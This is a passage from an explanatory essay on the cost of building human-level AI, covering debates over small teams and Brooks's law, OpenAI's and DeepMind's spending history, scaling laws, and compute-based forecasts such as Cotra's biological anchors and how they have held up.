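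Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could keep its lead. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread widely because other people could copy them. In a second debate, in 2011, he said that the Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh some advantage, but Edinburgh did not take over the world. Yudkowsky said at the same event that he pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". The team that built it would be much like those that already existed, and would combine a few deep insights of its own with published research. Hanson accepted that this might happen and was glad somebody was working on it, but he thought the chance was small.

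By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the size of *k* as an open research problem, though he still argued for an intelligence explosion. Carmack, by contrast, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he does not believe in fast takeoffs, so his hopes for a small team don't depend on self-improvement.

The cost of human-level AI depends mostly on how capable an AI has to be before it can do useful research on AI. If a weak, cheap program can start improving itself, the builders save nearly all of the cost. If the program has to be almost as good as a human researcher, they must first pay for most of a human-level AI, and self-improvement mainly makes it cheaper to go beyond human level. So far the evidence favours the more expensive case. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, but only after very large companies had spent heavily on them.

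### Large teams slow software down

*The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) gives the classic argument against large software teams. Frederick Brooks had managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for a family of IBM computers. He stated what people now call Brooks's law, which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

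Fred Brooks gives the example of a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only the first month's work, so nine person-months of work remain with two months left. The manager hires two more people, and one of the original three spends a month training them, which takes up three person-months. At the end of the third month, more than seven person-months of work remain for the five people, and the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

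Larger teams also have to communicate more. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while 200 people form 19,900. On OS/360, ten system designers wanted ten months to write the specifications, and the manager of a team of 150 promised to do it in seven. Brooks chose the larger team. It took ten months anyway, the specifications were much worse, and he estimated that the mistake added a year to debugging.

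Still, Brooks wrote that a small team is too slow for "really big systems". OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years, roughly the upper limit for Los Alamos. He imagined ten excellent programmers building it, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that easier communication made them seven times as productive again. They would still need about ten years, by which time the system might be obsolete.

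Whether Brooks's law favours a small AI team therefore depends on how much code the AI needs. If Carmack is right that it needs tens of thousands of lines, a few people are enough, and a large team would be slower. If the AI is more like OS/360 or Cyc, which took 2,000 person-years, it needs a larger team.

The law is also about adding people, not chips. A small team can increase its computing a hundredfold without training a hundred times as many new colleagues, though it needs some skilled engineers to keep the machines working together and may still need a very large budget.

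### Which premises have held up

| Premise | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only a few insights are missing | Mixed. A few simple ideas mattered greatly, but so did many small improvements. |
| The core program is short | Supported by the code of today's models. |
| A short program is cheap to develop | Undermined. Training costs far more than writing the core code. |
| The computers of 2009 were enough | Undermined for the methods that have worked. Untested for better ones. |
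| AI can help to improve AI | Supported. |
| A cheap, weak AI can improve itself to human level | Untested. Nobody has built a seed AI that could begin the process. |
| A small project can outrun the rest of the world | No small project has done so. |
| Small teams write software more efficiently | Supported for small programs, but not for very large ones. |

The best remaining hope for a small team is to find a method that learns with far less data and computing. Such methods are possible, because a child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. But the child's brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much of that evolution a programmer would have to reproduce.

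## Why did OpenAI and DeepMind decide that they needed billions?

OpenAI and DeepMind both began as small groups that set out to build AGI. In 2015 OpenAI's founders planned to raise $100 million, the amount Goertzel had called ample in 2008. By the summer of 2017 they thought the hardware alone might cost up to $10 billion. They had found that their experiments worked better with more computing power, and Google already had far more chips than they did. DeepMind's founders left less evidence of their reasoning. They sold their company to Google in 2014, and ten years later its staff cost about £1 billion a year.

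The sums that OpenAI's leaders and Musk named over the years were for different things.

| Date | Source | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | Altman and Brockman | $100 million | Starting the laboratory |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI |
| November 2017 | Brockman | At most $150 million | OpenAI's needs for 2018 |
| December 2018 | Musk | Billions a year | Keeping up with Google |
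| May 2026 | Brockman | $50 billion | OpenAI's computing in 2026 |

### A Manhattan Project with fifty researchers

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to ask whether the firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). Altman thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. His plan resembled the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, without the project's factories, but Los Alamos had about 40 times as many people.

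OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding commitments that December, but nobody had calculated that it needed that much. Musk had told the other founders to name a figure well above $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to provide whatever other donors did not. In a public reply to Musk's later lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the charity had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, a total of about $135 million, or roughly one-seventh of the announced sum. Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, apparently in February 2016, according to a list of court exhibits in The Tech Emails Files.

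At first, OpenAI's scientists did not think computing was the main obstacle. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing. He added that computers might also be too slow, but he could not tell. He wrote that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than talented people. Carmack made much the same case for small teams six years later.

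### What a video game changed

Sutskever's view had changed by the summer of 2017, when OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2024) published some of his emails while defending itself against Musk. The company chose which ones to release, and it wanted to show that Musk had agreed that it needed billions. But Sutskever wrote them seven years earlier, so they are better evidence of his thinking than anyone's later recollection.

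In June 2017 Sutskever explained that a laboratory can use a large cluster to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly. He thought 95% of progress came from big, fast experiments. Until shortly before then, nobody had been able to make hundreds of chips work together efficiently on one experiment, so Google could run more experiments than a university but not much larger ones. By 2017 several groups had solved that problem, and a cluster could run an experiment 100 times larger than one machine could in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that a competitive laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before.

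A small team could not make up for having fewer chips by running its experiments for longer. Sutskever observed that breakthroughs had usually come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments and cannot learn from them quickly enough. If a rival used 100 times as many chips for ten days, the small team would need nearly three years to run the same experiment, and another three to correct a mistake.

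In July he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He wrote that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially, but that there was reason to believe that AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

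The email contains no calculation for the $10 billion. It would have paid for nearly 4 million of the chips Sutskever wanted to buy, at about $2,700 each. He also expected hardware for this kind of AI to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If he meant at the same price, a dollar would have bought 10,000 times as much computing by 2021. At the long-run rate of 1.5 times a year, it would have bought only about five times as much, so his estimate may have been too low for that reason alone.

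McCarthy had joked that AI needed its Einsteins before its share of a Manhattan Project, but Sutskever now reversed the order. He thought several key ideas were still missing, and expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, just as physicists would make discoveries with a big enough particle accelerator. He also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years. That was far too optimistic, so his dates deserve less trust than his argument that experiments on better hardware would lead to the missing ideas.

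On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

### From $150 million to $50 billion a year

Greg Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI would eventually have to raise $10 billion. Musk thought this was impossible for a charity and said that donors who saw the figure would "run to the hills". But in private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes from the court record, Brockman wrote that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million in 2018 and that more money would not make the work go faster.

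The founders considered several ways to raise the money. In January 2018 they discussed selling $10 billion of digital tokens, nearly 280 times what Goertzel's SingularityNET had raised in its own token sale, but they dropped the idea within weeks. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, which OpenAI says would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately. The staff did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left in February. Brockman planned to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a massive data centre.

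That December Musk wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In the same email he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at zero without a dramatic change, so he was estimating what it would cost to compete with them, though people sometimes quote the line as an estimate of what AGI would cost.

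In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the charity, that could take investment but capped investors' earnings. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Brockman described it as a cash investment and said OpenAI planned to be a big customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, according to Where's Your Ed At's *How Does OpenAI Survive?* Some of the money would therefore go back to Microsoft to pay for computing. Some Microsoft executives doubted the deal was worthwhile, according to The Tech Portal's *Microsoft spent over $100Bn on OpenAI partnership during Musk vs OpenAI trial* (2026). The head of Azure engineering questioned whether projects like the Dota program had enough commercial value to justify so much infrastructure.

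Fortune (2024) reports that Altman told students at Stanford he did not care whether OpenAI spent $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and was making AGI.

The highest of those figures came two years later, when Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that OpenAI's computing costs had risen from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year for nine years. Even the 2017 figure is more than Goertzel's entire $25 million budget. Rooprai, reporting for Reuters, adds that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030.

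Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had spent more than $100 billion on the partnership, including investments, infrastructure and the cost of hosting OpenAI's models. His total and Brockman's $50 billion both include the cost of running ChatGPT and other products for customers, so neither is the cost of building a human-level AI. Still, OpenAI now expects to spend five times as much on computing in one year as Sutskever expected to spend on all the hardware for AGI.

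The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had needed investors. The jury answered only questions about the time limit for suing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). It found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. An antitrust question remained open, however, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

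### The evidence that more computing helps

OpenAI published its best-known evidence after its founders had decided that they needed billions. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated in May 2018 how much computing had gone into notable AI results since 2012. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in about five years. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, would have increased it only about sevenfold. The largest run on the paper's chart trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind.

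If the computing used in the largest run doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold a year. If a dollar also buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, the cost of the largest run rises nearly eightfold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have been followed by one that cost more than $20 billion in 2023. Growth therefore had to slow, and Epoch AI later estimated that computing grew four- to fivefold a year.

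*AI and Compute* showed that laboratories were using more computing, but it could not show that they had to. A study from January 2020 provided much better evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models, the largest of them more than a million times the size of the smallest. They measured each model's loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. When they spent computing in the most efficient way they could find, the loss followed a simple formula:

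L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing used in training, and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by about 11%, because 10<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.89. A loss of 2 would fall to about 1.78, and the probability the model typically gives to the correct next word would rise from about 14% to 17%.

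The return on each tenfold increase in cost was small, but the loss kept falling at the same rate over a very wide range, with no sign of stopping, and models with lower loss also turned out to be better at useful tasks. OpenAI tested the pattern later in 2020 with GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger than the biggest model in the study and had a loss close to the prediction. Two more tenfold increases in computing would raise the cost of a training run from GPT-3's $12 million to $1.2 billion, before any savings from cheaper chips and better methods.

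The formula also made it easier to raise money. Cyc's backers could not tell whether the next million rules would help, but a developer with a scaling law can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and estimate the loss of a large model before paying for it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023, predicting its final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing. Investors still could not tell what loss would correspond to human-level intelligence, which is the main difficulty in estimating the cost of AGI from the computing it would need.

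In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the models Kaplan and his colleagues had recommended in 2020 were too large for the amount of text used to train them. DeepMind's Chinchilla performed better than its earlier model Gopher with about the same amount of computing. Chinchilla had a quarter as many learned numbers but trained on more than four times as much text. The paper's formula also includes a minimum loss that no amount of computing can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

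The 2020 and 2022 formulas cover only the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the supply of good text is limited. Since late 2024, developers have also improved their models by spending much more on reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer before they answer. In both cases, more computing power improves performance on many difficult tasks, but the formulas do not predict by how much.

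### DeepMind's bills inside Google

DeepMind's founders were just as ambitious when they started in 2010. In a conversation with Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, Demis Hassabis recalled telling investors that step one was to solve intelligence and step two was to use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). Hassabis looked for money in the same circle as Yudkowsky. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, he spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute, because he wanted a minute with its funder, the billionaire Peter Thiel.

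IBTimes UK reports that Hassabis later described DeepMind as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". DeepMind then had just over 100 research scientists, so the comparison was with Apollo's single clear goal, not its cost. Google already owned the company by then, having paid £400 million for it in 2014 after Facebook also made an offer, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*.

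DeepMind's staff costs, according to its British accounts, were £105 million in 2016 and nearly doubled in each of the next two years. The figures for 2017 to 2019 come from eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London*, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*. The later figures come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

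| Year | Staff and related costs | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £200 million | £302 million loss |
| 2018 | £398 million | £470 million loss |
| 2019 | £468 million | £477 million loss |
| 2023 | £826 million | £113 million profit |
| 2024 | £1,012 million | £174 million profit |

DeepMind spent about £1.2 billion (roughly $1.5 billion) on staff from 2016 to 2019. Los Alamos cost about $1 billion in today's money and employed more people. *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020) reports that Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019.

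DeepMind made a profit of £44 million in 2020, its first in this series of accounts (DeepMind, 2021). Its revenue consists of fees from other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, and DeepMind adds a margin when it sets them. Alphabet therefore paid for the research both before and after 2020, first by covering DeepMind's losses and later by paying higher fees.

The accounts also leave out most of the computing. The computer equipment DeepMind itself owned at the end of 2024 had cost only £709,000. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 840 kilowatts, which is far too little to train a leading model. In 2019 DeepMind attributed part of a £149 million rise in expenses to technical infrastructure, so Google has charged it for some computing. But other parts of the group own the chips, and no published account shows the full cost of DeepMind's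 research.

In a 2017 email, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its first champion Go program. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in total.

### Did science or competition raise the bill?

The laboratories may instead have spent billions because they were racing each other. Altman wanted to beat Google from the start. Sutskever's 2017 plan included an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which he hoped to secure through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. Microsoft invested partly to make Azure the leader in AI computing before Google could. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had restructured because it needed to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind.

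Competition raised the cost of staff. In 2019 DeepMind spent about £470,000 per employee, more than four times the $130,000 that Goertzel had budgeted, though DeepMind's figure includes some costs besides pay. Brockman wrote in 2018 that OpenAI was losing candidates almost entirely because rivals paid more. Much of the recent spending on computing also pays for serving customers. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had wanted profit all along. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026) puts the value of Microsoft's stake at $135 billion, about ten times the $13 billion it had invested.

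But competition can't explain why larger training runs produced better models. Kaplan and his colleagues found the relationship by measuring their own models, and it would have been the same if OpenAI had no rivals. Laboratories could gain an advantage by buying more computing only because it improved their models.

The race had more influence on when the laboratories spent the money. Computing that costs $10 billion would cost about $1.3 billion five years later if prices fell at their long-run rate. A laboratory with no competitors could have run small experiments while it waited for prices to fall, though progress would have been slower because finding out what works at large scale takes large experiments. OpenAI's founders never seriously considered waiting, since they had started the laboratory to build human-level AI before Google did.

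## How can the cost be estimated from the computation required?

Ilya Sutskever wrote in 2017 that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, but he gave no calculation. Other forecasters estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a human-level AI, divide by the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and work out when somebody would pay that much. But nobody knows how many FLOP it would take. In the best-known attempt, from 2020, Ajeya Cotra considered estimates from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, so the highest price was ten trillion times the lowest. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices have held up fairly well, but better methods have reduced the computation needed much faster than she expected.

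### From FLOP to dollars

Suppose a chip and its share of the data centre cost $45,000, and the chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at full speed. Each dollar then buys about 2.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per second. If the chip lasts three years, or 95 million seconds, and averages 40% of full speed, each dollar buys about 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in total.

| FLOP needed | Cost |
|---|---|
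| 10<sup>26</sup> | $120 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | $1.2 billion |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | $12 billion |
| 10<sup>29</sup> | $120 billion |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | $1.2 trillion |

The cost is proportional to the number of FLOP needed. One large company could pay for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost about 4% of American GDP. The Manhattan Project's $30 billion would buy about 2.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

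These costs cover only the final training run, which can be a small part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train, but OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024, according to a comment on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

A 2022 forum post, *Quick sanity check*, made a rough estimate by multiplying a high figure for the brain's speed, 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second, by the first ten years of a child's life. The result was about 1,000 times the computing used for GPT-3. That much computing would cost $12 billion at GPT-3's price, or perhaps $100 billion if the buyer had to outbid everyone else for chips. At the prices in the table, it would cost less than $400 million. OpenAI has since spent about that much on GPT-4.5, which was not a human-level AI, so this estimate was probably too low for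 the methods of 2025.

In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak started from the size of the model instead. He guessed that an AI able to do many office jobs would need at least 10 trillion to 100 trillion learned numbers. A larger model also needs proportionally more text, so a model ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much to train. He estimated that training would cost $50 billion for the smaller model and $5 trillion for the larger one. He thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never be built.

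### Carey's limit on the trend

In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, a 2018 article for the research group AI Impacts, Ryan Carey estimated how long the growth in training computation described in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* could continue. He put the cost of the largest training run at about $10 million and calculated that it was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He took $200 billion, or about 1% of American GDP, as the most that a project like Apollo or the Manhattan Project might spend. The cost would reach that limit in five or six years, around 2024. Under other assumptions about budgets and chip prices, he estimated that the trend could last between 3.5 and 10 years.

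Carey was right that the growth could not last, but it slowed long before it reached his limit of $200 billion. GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, one five-hundredth of that amount. Carey had also estimated that 3.5 more years of the trend would provide enough computing to simulate a human mind thinking for 18 years. Cotra developed this comparison with the brain in much more detail.

### Cotra's biological anchors

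In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020), who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. By transformative AI she meant a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates on six comparisons with biology, or "anchors", and warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

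Three of them start from the brain's speed. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains the steps. The brain has about 10<sup>15</sup> connections, each carries about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. (The report Cotra relied on gave a range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>.) Cotra assumed that a machine would be ten times less efficient and would therefore need 10<sup>16</sup>. At about ten FLOP per learned number, the model would have 10<sup>15</sup> learned numbers, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3.

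Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate that training would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP multiplied by the "effective horizon" in seconds. The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. It might be one second for playing a slot machine and ten years for founding a company. Cotra did not know which horizon a transformative AI would need, so she considered three ranges.

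| Anchor | Basis | FLOP | Weight | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | $100 billion |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% | $1 quadrillion |
| Genome | One learned number per byte of the genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | $10 quadrillion |
| Medium horizon | Feedback in 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | $300 quadrillion |
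| Long horizon | Feedback in 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% | $100 quintillion |
| Evolution | All animals with nerve cells, throughout history | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | $1 septillion |

The FLOP figures are the central values in a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. The 2020 price of $1 per 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and the weights are from Alexander, though Epoch AI gives the short- and long-horizon weights the other way round. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

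A simple calculation for the lifetime anchor multiplies the brain's speed by about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate a great deal, partly because engineers rarely match the efficiency of living things. Without the increase, the estimate would have implied that existing AI systems had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the number of animals alive at any time by the computation a nematode (a tiny worm) performs per second and by the time since the first nerve cells appeared.

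The genome anchor uses almost the same figure that Kurzweil used to argue that the program would be short. Its cost estimate is still enormous, because a genome has to grow into a brain before anyone can see how well it works.

### When somebody could afford it

Cotra expected the cost to fall because the amount of computing a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and better methods would halve the FLOP needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise to $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

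Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of American GDP, a ceiling she based partly on the Manhattan Project. That share is 2.5 times what either the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its peak year. One percent of GDP was about $305 billion in 2025, close to the whole Manhattan Project's cost of $285 billion when converted by share of GDP.

Between 2020 and 2045, the price of computing would halve ten times. If better methods also halved the FLOP needed ten times, the total cost under the medium-horizon anchor would fall about a millionfold, from $300 quadrillion to $290 billion, which is below the ceiling. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2052, because she also gave weight to more expensive possibilities. She put the chance of it arriving by 2031 at 10%, and by 2100 at almost 80%.

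At these rates the cost falls tenfold about every four years, so a tenfold error in the estimated cost moves the date by only about four years. Alexander tested this by changing several inputs at once, including cutting the spending ceiling to 0.1% of GDP, and the median date moved only to about 2065. The method can therefore give a useful date even when its cost estimate is off by a factor of ten or more.

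### Is the brain any guide?

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations, rejects the whole approach. It begins with Moravec's 1988 forecast, which missed by only two years on the speed of supercomputers but was wrong about when human-level AI would follow.

Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing from a graph, but he knew almost nothing about how much a mind needs at each level of knowledge. Yudkowsky thinks that a builder who understood intelligence well could match the brain with less computing than the brain uses. One reason, which he gave in 2001, is that a fast chip can do steps one after another that slow nerve cells have to do all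 at once.

This is a good reason to expect that a cheaper method exists, though it doesn't show that anyone will find it soon. Epoch AI's summary suggests treating Cotra's calculation as a soft upper limit, because it describes a brute-force method and researchers may find a better one. That answers part of Yudkowsky's criticism, but an upper limit is little help in setting a budget if the true cost might be a thousandth of it.

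David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, found a more specific weakness. Cotra estimated AI's efficiency partly by comparing other natural and engineered systems, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. These comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could not show how good AI methods were in 2020. At the rate Cotra assumed, better methods would reduce the FLOP needed about 250-fold in 20 years, so the same starting figure could not be right for both 2000 and 2020.

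Critics also object to using the computing done by nematodes as a basis for the estimate. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) defends the calculation, arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out and that using the medium-horizon anchor alone would barely change the date, though he admits that this may just be luck. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) answers that averaging several guesses works only if each has some connection to the answer, and that the nematodes' computing has none. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five, but a single guess that is wrong by a factor of a billion ruins the result.

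### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: below 1% by 2043

Open Philanthropy later held an essay contest on such questions. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a demanding standard that required AI and robots to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They listed ten conditions for this and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

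| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% |
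| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not prevent it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The two hardware conditions do much of the work. If both were certain, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 5%.

The estimated running cost also depends mainly on how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's speed at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's middle value of 10<sup>15</sup>. At 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, an AI that needed 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second would cost about $430,000 an hour to run, while one that needed 10<sup>15</sup> would cost about $4. They allowed for AI needing up to 10,000 times more or less computation than the brain, with a 20% chance that it fell outside that range. But they expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years, so AI would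 still be too expensive across most of their range.

Existing AI gives some reason to think they were too pessimistic about this step. In late 2024 METR, a group that tests AI models, found that the best models could match researchers working for about four hours on AI engineering problems, at roughly a tenth of the cost, according to *Takeoff speeds update*. The tests covered only some kinds of work, and people improved more than the models when both were given more time.

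They thought chip production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. Production has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. That was one supplier's best quarter, so it doesn't show how long such growth will last.

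Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Even if every condition had an 80% chance, the combined probability would be only 11%. They reply that every condition is necessary and that each probability already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. That is a fair defence for their target, which includes robots and worldwide deployment, and which they gave a 0.4% chance of being met by 2043. They thought it much more likely that someone would build a human-level AI by then.

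### How the forecasts turned out

Cotra's forecasts are easier to check because researchers now have several more years of data. The table shows growth per year. Most of the later figures are Epoch AI data that Crox collected in 2025.

| Input | Cotra's forecast | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | $1 billion | about $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Growth in spending | 1.4 times after 2025 | about 2.5 times |
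| Growth in computing per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Improvement from better methods | 1.3 to 1.4 times | about 3 times |

Cotra's $1 billion was a good forecast for 2020, when the most expensive training run had cost only a few million dollars. Spending has since grown faster than she expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 figure, though this covers all of the company's computing, while Cotra was forecasting the cost of one run.

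The main surprise was how quickly methods improved. Cotra had based her forecast on a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because she expected transformative AI to be a harder problem. Alexander explains that later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy gains. Cotra had written that she had "done very little research" on this input. Over six years, the difference between methods improving 1.3 times a year, roughly the rate she assumed, and 3 times a year compounds to a factor of about 150.

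The newer figures from Genewein and colleagues imply that the cost of a given result falls 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have fallen about 8,300-fold between 2020 and 2026.

| Anchor | Cost in 2020 | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $100 billion | $12 million |
| Short horizon | $1 quadrillion | $120 billion |
| Medium horizon | $300 quadrillion | $36 trillion |

The lifetime anchor's price of $12 million, which a small team could afford, is almost certainly too low for a transformative AI. Companies have spent many times that on single runs without producing an AI that everybody accepts as human-level. The short-horizon price is about what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of GDP. The medium-horizon price is more than a year of American GDP, but at the same rate of decline it would fall below Cotra's ceiling in about 2029 instead of the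 mid-2040s.

More detailed models have moved in the same direction. In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to 2040. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which uses scaling laws instead of the brain to estimate the computation required, gave a median of 2036, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, and his version predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures and his own estimate of how much AI research 2024's AI systems could automate, and got about 2030.

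Writers disagree about whether this vindicates Cotra's method. Alexander thinks it largely does, because correcting one or two inputs gives a plausible date. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* instead credits Yudkowsky, who had expected a change in AI methods to make the calculation unreliable. The post argues that this happened when developers began letting models reason for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that longer reasoning quickly becomes more expensive than hiring a person, so it can't replace larger training runs for long. If it does keep replacing some of them, an estimate based only on training FLOP will leave out a growing part of the cost.

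Crox also thinks spending cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year much beyond 2030. By then, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for the data centres to train its next model, and a similar amount to run it for customers. He doubts investors would pay this unless AGI already looked very close.

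## What do the largest AI systems cost to build today?

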